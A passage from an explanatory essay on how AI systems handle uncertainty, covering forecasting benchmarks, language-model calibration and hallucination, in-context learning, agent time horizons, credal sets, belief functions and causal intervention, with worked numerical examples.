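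So many teams used so many methods that the method is probably not the main cause of the error. Missing data is a more likely cause, because about 2,100 training families is a small sample for so many variables. To find out what else the data lacked, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their analysis in 2024. They found important influences that the surveys could in principle have measured but didn't, and others that arose only after the age of 9, which nobody could have recorded in time. Some of the error was therefore unavoidable from that starting point, though the contest results don't show how much.

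### Forecasting contests

Forecasts of wars, elections and prices are useful for testing AI because, if researchers ask about events that haven't happened yet, the answers can't be in a model's training data.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench on this principle in 2024. It regularly gives language models new questions and scores their answers when the outcomes are known. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from frequently updated statistics. The models are compared with people, including superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In the first round, the superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best model did about as well as members of the public.

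The gap had narrowed by October 2025. Adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081, and that of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was 0.101. Someone who gave a 72% probability to what actually happened every time would score about 0.08, and someone who gave 68% would score about 0.10. The institute's trend line projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. But on the market questions, the best model was given the current market price and stayed very close to it, so those forecasts depended largely on human ones.

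Metaculus is a website where thousands of people publish forecasts and receive scores. In its Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on the same questions. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup and fourth that autumn, in a field of more than 500. The scoring favours anyone who answers every question and updates often, which is far easier for a program than for a person with limited time. In a separate series of Metaculus contests, the best programs competed against small teams of professional forecasters, and the professionals won in every quarter up to the middle of 2025.

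When superforecasters beat a model that can search the same public information, the difference between their scores is a fair estimate of the error due to the model's method. In October 2025 the difference was 0.02, about a fifth of the model's total error. The rest comes from information that nobody in the contest had, such as a government's private intentions, and from events that were still undecided when the forecasts closed. No one knows the lowest achievable score, so a tie between machines and superforecasters wouldn't show that either had reached it.

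These forecasting contests measure calibration better than almost any other test in this dispute, and they require no change to the rules of probability. But someone has to write each question and define what counts as a yes, which turns part of the large world into a small one before the forecasting begins. A contest in autumn 2019 could have scored forecasts about a new coronavirus only if someone had thought to ask about one.

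## Language models and agents: what they know about their own uncertainty, 2020 to 2026

A language model has to state a probability in a forecasting contest, but in everyday use it usually answers without one, and the user has to guess how far to trust it. Whether the model has a reliable probability to report depends on its training, and a later stage of training can undo what an earlier one achieved.

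### Probabilities of words

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The loss is −log p, as it is for image classifiers, but here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

Suppose that 80% of the texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

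−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 80%. It rises to 0.69 when q is 50% and 0.93 when q is 99%. Training therefore rewards accurate probabilities of what people write. The remaining 20% measures how often writers get the capital wrong, even though it is certainly Canberra.

On exam questions, the probability that an answer comes next in the text is nearly the same as the probability that it is correct, because the text after a question usually gives the correct answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions was about 0.7% after training on text. The error rose to about 7.4% after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward whole answers that they prefer. That stage does not use the word-by-word loss, so nothing in it corrects a model that becomes too confident.

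*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models, now several generations past GPT-4, complete more tasks than earlier models but are still poor at distinguishing the tasks they completed from the ones they failed. This is a different fault from poor calibration. A forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 40% of days, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a model can be calibrated and still not show its user which results to check.

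### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns training on text, and it compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a judge sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half drawn at random from the plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

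rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. Training on text tends to keep δ small, because if the statements above the threshold had too much probability in total, scaling them all down would reduce the loss. For birthdays V/E is also small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't recognise the right date will therefore write wrong dates.

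Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn only those that appear in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The figure comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating the chance of seeing something new. If a naturalist has recorded 100 birds, and 20 species appear only once on the list, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to an unlisted species.

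The delivery robot's designers can also use Turing's method to get a principled probability for "something else", as long as objects keep turning up on the street in the same way. But they can't use it to predict what the new object will do.

Reasoning can't reveal a stranger's birthday, but it can correct errors caused by a poor method. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one.

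The second part of the explanation concerns scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score becomes

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p exceeds 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

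OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 by testing two of its own models on short factual questions. The last two columns apply the two scoring rules to the results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −2.01 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.56 |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini does slightly better, although it was wrong almost three times as often. With the penalty, both models score lower than a model that never answers, because even the more cautious one was right on fewer than half of the questions it attempted.

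### Objections, and a different reward

One objection concerns the meaning of "fact". *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but it assumes that somebody can tell them apart.

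The argument about scoring is also incomplete. A survey of benchmarks shows that they reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if they stopped rewarding it. And a penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will keep answering under the 3-point penalty and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

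Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT addressed this second problem in 2025 by training a model to state its confidence, q, along with each answer. The reward was

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.64 on average, and one that is 50% likely earns 0.25. The model therefore gains nothing by deliberately giving a bad answer and admitting it.

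On questions that require combining facts from several articles, calibration error was 37% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3% with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy. Calibration improved less on other datasets, much as it did for image classifiers tested on shifted data. The method needs a correct answer to mark against, and all it adds to ordinary reinforcement learning is a scoring rule from 1950, so it favours the "no new theory" reading wherever answers can be checked.

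### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although reading them changed none of its adjustable numbers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggested that the model was in effect applying Bayes' rule. Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model learns to infer what kind of document it is reading. Given a prompt, it infers the hidden concept that the examples share:

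P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose the prompt is "2 → 4, 3 → 9, 5 →", and the model initially assigns a 70% probability to doubling and 30% to squaring. The first example fits both concepts equally well, so these probabilities don't change. Suppose the second example has a 99% chance of appearing under squaring and a 1% chance under doubling, where it would be a misprint. The probability of squaring then rises to 0.297/0.304, or about 98%, and the model continues with 25.

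Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents and found that they learned from examples in this way. Larger networks learned better than smaller ones with the same training loss. The order of the examples also affected the answers, which the simplest version of the theory doesn't explain. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent examples, and the product is the same in any order.

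In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes published a stricter test. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she expects to make after one more observation. Suppose she starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely and sees 7 heads in 10 flips. She gives the next flip a 66.7% chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 69.2% and a tail would lower it to 61.5%. The average, weighted by her 66.7% chance of heads and 33.3% chance of tails, is again 66.7%. Falck and colleagues had several language models continue sequences of data and found that the models' forecasts broke this rule. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires, and the researchers concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

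A rival account is that the network carries out something like a short training run while it reads. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites proofs that suitably designed transformers, the networks behind most language models, can do this. The paper proposes comparing the network's output with the exact Bayesian answer on problems small enough to calculate it. The two accounts partly overlap, since on simple problems a training run can end close to the Bayesian answer.

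Recent work mostly treats Bayes' rule as an approximate description. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) includes a theoretical bound of log(N)/τ on the error in learning from a prompt of length τ, where the source mixes N components. The bound halves when the prompt doubles in length, but rises only slightly when the number of components doubles. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical use. It treats examples as evidence and steering, which alters a model's internal numbers while it runs, as a change in the prior.

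If the Bayesian description is roughly right, learning from a prompt has the same limit as the balloon case, because the examples can only select among concepts the model learned in training. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a modern model has a very long list of concepts or combines them well. The violations that Falck's group found matter in practice because a model's stated confidence after ten examples may not mean what a statistician would expect.

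### Questions without a well-founded probability

Calibration tests need questions with checkable answers. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) built a benchmark of 79 questions, divided into four categories, that are intended to have no well-founded answer or probability.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecasts without precedent | Will anyone use aerosols to cool the whole planet before 2040? |
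| Invented facts and terms | Does the first player have a forced win in a made-up board game? |
| Open-ended dilemmas | Which of two patients with the same clinical profile should get the only ventilator? |
| Strategic uncertainty | How should a player open a ten-round game with a partner of unknown strategy? |

A question qualified only if it had no defensible base rate and little coverage in training texts. Bogdan also asked several AI models each question with fixed answer options, and replaced any question on which they agreed on a definite answer. The right answer in the main test was "cannot be determined". Only 31 questions suited this automatic marking, including 20 forecasts and no dilemmas. Bogdan added 14 control questions about arithmetic and chance, then asked seven models all 45 questions under five instructions, ranging from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps.

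When asked to answer directly, the models chose "cannot be determined" on 77.1% of attempts. When told to reason first, they chose it on 62.1% to 66.5% of attempts, depending on the instruction. On the control questions, reasoning lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The drop was large in three Qwen models, but the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each inconclusive, and the smallest model improved with reasoning. In one planned check, which let the effect of reasoning vary by question, the probability that reasoning did harm was 93.5%, just below the 95% that the main test required. The newest model dates from September 2025, and the study included none specifically trained to reason at length.

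The benchmark's definition of a right answer is a bigger problem. One question asks whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. Most physicists would probably put the chance low, and a forecaster could give a probability and receive a Brier score in 2035. On this benchmark, a model that considers the question and answers "no" is wrong. The design called for about half of the forecasting questions to come from projects such as Metaculus, whose members assign them probabilities.

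At least one of the invented questions also seems to have a definite answer. In it, a "fnobel" is a sequence in which each term is at most (1 + 1/k) times the one before, and the model must decide whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a fnobel of order 1. The kth term is 2 − 1/k, so each step adds 1/k − 1/(k + 1), which is less than 1/k. The largest increase allowed is always at least 1/k, because no term is below 1. The sequence therefore satisfies the inequality at every step, although "order" is never defined. In the pilot, one model answered "cannot be determined" more often after longer reasoning, and Bogdan counted this as recognising uncertainty.

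The results are stronger evidence that reasoning makes some models less willing to abstain than that it worsens their judgment. Bogdan's theory has a similar limitation. Much like Gigerenzer's rules of thumb, it gives a point at which to stop considering evidence, but it derives that point as optimal only by penalising the agent for becoming more certain of its own reliability. Bogdan acknowledges that the result doesn't hold if the agent simply maximises expected utility. The calculation uses ordinary probabilities throughout, so it doesn't support the need for new axioms of probability.

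### Reliability over long tasks

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running programs. A long task gives it many chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To reach 90%, the agent needs about 99.9% per step. This calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Real agents can detect and correct mistakes, but an early false assumption can also make every later step wrong.

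METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, which it calls the agent's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It has since doubled faster, about every four months.

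The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter than at 50%. If every minute of a task carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, that gives 44 minutes, but METR estimated about 25 minutes.

The gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When an agent has a 50% success rate, its success on a given task therefore depends mostly on the task rather than on luck. An agent with the same time horizon would be far more useful if it could recognise beforehand the tasks it would always fail.

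METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR reports no 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Errors in the human completion times also distort the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR (2026) estimated very roughly that correcting these errors would lower the best models' 50% horizons by 30% and raise their 80% horizons by 20%. For example, reported horizons of ten hours and one hour would become seven hours and 72 minutes, so the ratio would fall from ten to about six.

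Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons also vary by field. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

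In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons on real work than METR's chart implies. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. This is a fair reason not to read the chart as a forecast about jobs. But employees choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they give better agents messier work, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents improve.

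METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

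### Agents on unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues studied judgment more closely by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The answers weren't online, and the papers' authors could grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar faults.

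The second question was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents treated negative results from small experiments as nearly decisive and gave up on ideas too soon. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it were real and report one falsely 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a negative result lowers the probability that the idea is right only to 0.35/0.825, or 42%.

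The agents' own automated reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewers may not have been good judges, however. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

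The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or settled too early on one idea. Each diagnosis suggests its own remedy, but none suggests that the agents needed a different theory of probability to see that six failed attempts don't prove something impossible.

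## Extending probability with sets of distributions and with causes

A robot that gives a 50% probability that a shape is a dog may have seen thousands of similar shapes, half of them dogs, or it may never have seen anything like it. Some researchers want to represent that difference by replacing the single distribution with a set of distributions. Others worry more that even a perfectly accurate distribution predicts only what a system will observe if it leaves the world alone, not what will happen if it changes something. Both groups' proposals are developed enough for others to test.

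### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays £100.

| Bet | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

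Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both choices, because the first requires P(red) > P(black), while the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red).

A credal set does support both choices. It contains every distribution that fits what the player knows. Here, those distributions have P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = q and P(yellow) = 2/3 − q, for every q from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case rule judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning under any distribution in the set. Red then beats black by 1/3 to 0, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 2/3 to 1/3. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which conditions on a person's choices lead to this rule.

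Cuzzolin cites Ellsberg's result as evidence that Knightian uncertainty changes how people behave. It does change their behaviour, but a follower of Savage can reply that they are making a mistake. The player has no reason to favour black over yellow, so he could give each colour a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

### Lower and upper expectations

The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory on this idea in 1991, starting from prices, as de Finetti had. The lower expectation of a ticket is the highest price at which a person is willing to buy it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which he is willing to sell it. With a credal set, these are

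lower expectation of X = the smallest expected value of X under any distribution in the set

upper expectation of X = the largest expected value of X under any distribution in the set

For a ticket that pays £1 if the ball is black, the lower expectation is £0 and the upper is about £0.67. At prices in between, the player neither buys nor sells. The Dutch book argument doesn't rule this out, because a player with two prices for each ticket is safe from a guaranteed loss as long as at least one distribution puts every ticket's expected value within the range set by its two prices.

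Lower probabilities do not always follow Kolmogorov's addition rule. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but "black or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, give a reason to relax the rule. Under it, low confidence in an event requires high confidence in its opposite, although someone with little information might reasonably have low confidence in both. Each distribution in the set still obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, so the theory adds to ordinary probability more than it contradicts it.

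A person learns by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but a set that is too wide never narrows. If one distribution gives probability 1 to exactly one of the 60 balls being black, no run of black draws will change that probability. Walley therefore proposed a narrower set in 1996. If k of n draws are black, the probability that the next one is black runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s), where s controls how cautious the learner is. With s = 2, the interval is 0% to 100% before any draws, 42% to 58% after 5 black balls in 10 draws, and 49.9% to 50.1% after 500 in 1,000.

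So the interval distinguishes ignorance from strong evidence of even odds. But a Bayesian can do this too, with a distribution over the unknown proportion, as Cheeseman did with his black box. The two approaches differ mainly when data are scarce, since the Bayesian must still choose a starting distribution.

### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976 developed a related theory that assigns weights, called masses, to sets of outcomes. For Ellsberg's urn, the set {red} has a mass of 1/3 and the set {black, yellow} has a mass of 2/3, which is not divided between the two colours. Belief in an event is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. Black has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3, the same limits as before.

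Suppose the delivery robot has two detectors, and the object ahead is a box, a dog or a child. One detector, which has an 80% chance of working, reports a living thing. The other, which has a 60% chance of working, reports that the object is not a dog. A broken detector's report carries no information. If the detectors fail independently, Dempster's rule multiplies the masses and assigns each product to the set of outcomes that remain possible.

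| | "Not a dog" detector works (60%) | It is broken (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Living thing" detector works (80%) | Child: 0.48 | Dog or child: 0.32 |
| It is broken (20%) | Box or child: 0.12 | Box, dog or child: 0.08 |

The belief that the object is a child is 48%, and the plausibility is 100%. For a dog the figures are 0% and 40%, and for a box they are 0% and 20%. The designers get these limits without specifying how common children are on that street, which Bayes' rule would require.

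Zadeh found a case in which Dempster's rule gives an absurd result. One doctor assigns 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, while another assigns 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The rule discards the contradictory combinations, which make up 99.99% of the total, and rescales the rest, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Bayes' rule gives the same wrong answer from the same inputs, much as it gave the robot a 92% probability that a balloon was a box. The usual remedy is for each doctor to assign some mass to the complete list of diagnoses, in case he is wrong.

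### Objections to sets of distributions

Learning something can make a credal set wider, an effect called dilation. Take the red balls out of Ellsberg's urn, so that the fraction of black balls, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. A friend draws a ball, tosses a fair coin and hides both. The probability of heads is exactly 50%. She then says that they match, which means heads with black or tails with yellow. The chance of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, so

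P(heads | match) = ½q / ½ = q

The player's probability of heads went from exactly 50% to anywhere between 0% and 100%. If his friend had said that the coin and ball didn't match, the probability would be 1 − q, which is just as uncertain. A player who follows the worst-case rule might therefore pay his friend not to tell him. Defenders reply that the wide interval is correct, because her report connects the coin to a ball about which he knows nothing. He can also decide on his bet before she speaks and keep to it.

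Choices made at different times can also conflict. In an example adapted from one Howard Raiffa published in 1961, a fair coin decides which £100 ticket a man gets from the original urn.

| | Heads | Tails | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Red | Black or yellow | None |
| Plan B | Black | Red or yellow | £1 |

Before the toss, both plans have a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, since ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 and ½q + ½(1 − q) both equal ½, so he chooses plan B for the extra pound. If the coin lands heads, he holds a ticket on black, which is worth nothing in the worst case, and he will pay £5 to swap it for one on red. If it lands tails, he will also pay £5 to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow". Either way, he ends up with the ticket from plan A and £4 less than if he had chosen plan A.

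He can avoid this by sticking to his original plan. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a suitable choice of credal set also prevents the conflict. Here, the set would have to let the urn's contents differ between heads and tails. The worst case for plan B would then be ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3, or 1/6, and he would choose plan A from the start. But he knows the coin doesn't affect the urn, so he would be guarding against something impossible. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory built on credal sets, instead changes how they are updated.

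The worst-case rule can also be too cautious. Suppose a delivery earns £5, and the robot's credal set puts the chance of a £10,000 accident between 0 and 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, each delivery loses £5 on average, so the robot makes no deliveries. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the robot gives up an average profit of £4 per delivery, and it never gathers the records that would narrow the interval.

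The designers could use a narrower set or give some weight to the best case. They could also follow the philosopher Isaac Levi and allow any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. But they would then have to justify the width of the set, the weight or the final choice among the allowed options, which is hardly easier than choosing a prior.

### The list is still necessary

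None of this solves the balloon problem. Every distribution in the credal set for Ellsberg's urn gives a green ball a probability of zero, so its lower and upper probabilities are also zero. The robot's mass on "box, dog or child" represents complete ignorance about which of the three it is facing, but it still excludes balloons.

Some versions allow for outcomes that aren't on the list. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets let belief functions put mass on the empty set to show that the truth may lie outside the list. With Walley's formula and s = 2, if a robot has recorded 998 objects and all of them were on its list, the chance that the next one is new is between 0% and 0.2%. Like Turing's estimate, this limit is useful if the street stays the same, but it doesn't predict how the new object will behave. Credal sets are much better suited to handling unknown probabilities than unlisted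 outcomes.

### The case for epistemic AI

Cuzzolin, Manchingal and others call their approach epistemic AI. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that systems should start from ignorance and let evidence reduce it. Their example is drawing from an unknown pack of cards, which may have duplicates, missing cards or jokers. A Bayesian must choose a prior over possible packs even without any relevant experience, and that choice may determine the answer if there are few draws.

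They concede that a Bayesian can put a distribution over the priors, but object that this takes a great deal of computation in large problems. They say they want to generalise Bayesian methods rather than abandon them, which is the moderate form of the "new axioms" reading.

Their best-known system is the random-set network, which Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, built on belief functions. It works as follows:

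1. Choose some sets of labels. A hundred labels have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets, so the researchers kept the 100 single labels and added 200 sets whose photographs a trained network found similar.
2. Train the network to give each set a number. For a photograph of a cat, the correct number is 1 for {cat} and {cat, dog}, and 0 for {dog, horse}.
3. Add penalties to the loss so that the numbers correspond to masses that aren't negative and don't total more than 1.
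4. To make a prediction, divide each set's mass equally among its labels and choose the label with the highest total.

The researchers compared it with a single ordinary network and an ensemble of five, all with the same basic design. The last two rows of the table give the chance that a network is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar photograph than about a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%.

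| Test | Random-set network | Ensemble of five | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 4.84% | 4.82% | 6.69% |
| Calibration error, ImageNet | 14.2% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Noticing house numbers, after training on CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
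| Noticing unlisted objects, after training on ImageNet | 60.4% | 55.4% | 54.3% |

The random-set network was about one percentage point more accurate than the five-network ensemble, despite being a single network. Its largest advantages were on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs. Even there, it detected objects outside its list of classes only slightly more often than guessing would.

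There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The researchers used the same training settings for every system instead of tuning each one, and those settings may have suited some systems better than others. The single network's calibration error on ImageNet is suspiciously high. A network that is right 79% of the time can be overconfident by at most 21 percentage points on average, so much of its 40% error must come from underconfidence, which temperature scaling might have corrected. The ensemble also took 13 seconds per photograph, nearly 7,000 times the 2 milliseconds that one network took, although five networks should take only about five times as long as one.

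More importantly, the results in the table don't use the credal set directly. They are based on uncertainty in the single ordinary distribution produced by dividing the masses equally. In Ellsberg's urn, the same step gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so a player who used it would be indifferent between red and black. The credal set did become much wider on some unfamiliar photographs, from an average of 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 26 on house numbers. But it was only slightly wider on the unlisted objects, at 27 points, than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 24.

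### A fairer comparison

If one system uses sets and another uses a single distribution, any difference in their scores may come from the training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Cuzzolin, avoided this problem in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* by using the same networks for both representations.

In the earlier example of an ensemble, five networks gave "dog" probabilities that ranged from 30% to 95%. The ordinary approach treats the five answers as equally likely. The credal approach uses only the lowest and highest and allows any probability between them, with similar limits for every other label. Engineers can do this with any ensemble they have already trained, for example by using the software package *probly* (2026), and it requires no extra training. The resulting set may be too wide, however. *Learning Credal Ensembles via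 Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that with more than two labels, the set can include distributions that don't lie between the networks' answers.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to turn each representation, distributions and credal sets, into an uncertainty score, on six types of network and 14 benchmarks. Neither representation was better throughout. When networks could decline to classify photographs they were likely to get wrong, the best scores were almost equal, at 0.9823 for distributions and 0.9822 for credal sets on CIFAR-10.

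Credal sets were better than distributions at detecting unfamiliar photographs. When those photographs showed house numbers, the best credal score was 83.0% and the best score from distributions was 81.7%. But the other two uncertainty formulas applied to the same distributions gave only about 77%, so the choice of formula mattered more than the choice between sets and distributions. The best credal formula also has to consider every possible set of labels, which is impractical when there are many labels.

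This is close to the kind of test the "new axioms" reading needs, and it supports that reading only weakly. Better-designed credal systems may perform better. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles trained to produce intervals detected unfamiliar data better than standard ensembles and performed similarly on familiar data. Wang and colleagues also left out random-set networks, because nobody has a general way to build one from an ordinary network's predictions.

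In their position paper, Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to score predictions that are sets, that most of the methods don't guarantee how often their predictions contain the truth, and that it is an open question whether the methods will work for foundation models. Manchingal adapted the random-set method to Llama 2, a language model from 2023, but current models are far larger and more capable.

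### Observing and acting

Judea Pearl's proposal concerns a different gap. Suppose engineers notice that their delivery robot beeps half the time, that people are standing around it half the time, and that the two usually happen together.

| | People nearby | Nobody nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Robot beeping | 40% | 10% |
| Robot silent | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps the robot beeps because people are in its way. Then people are nearby 50% of the time, and the robot beeps 80% of the time when they are there and 20% when they aren't. Or perhaps people come to look because it beeps. Then the robot beeps 50% of the time, and people are nearby 80% of the time when it beeps and 20% when it is silent. Both models give exactly the four percentages in the table, so no amount of watching can distinguish them. But they give different probabilities if the engineers take control of the beeper.

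| Chance that people are nearby | If people cause beeping | If beeping attracts people |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot happens to be silent | 20% | 20% |
| When engineers switch the beeper off | 50% | 20% |
| When engineers keep the beeper on | 50% | 80% |

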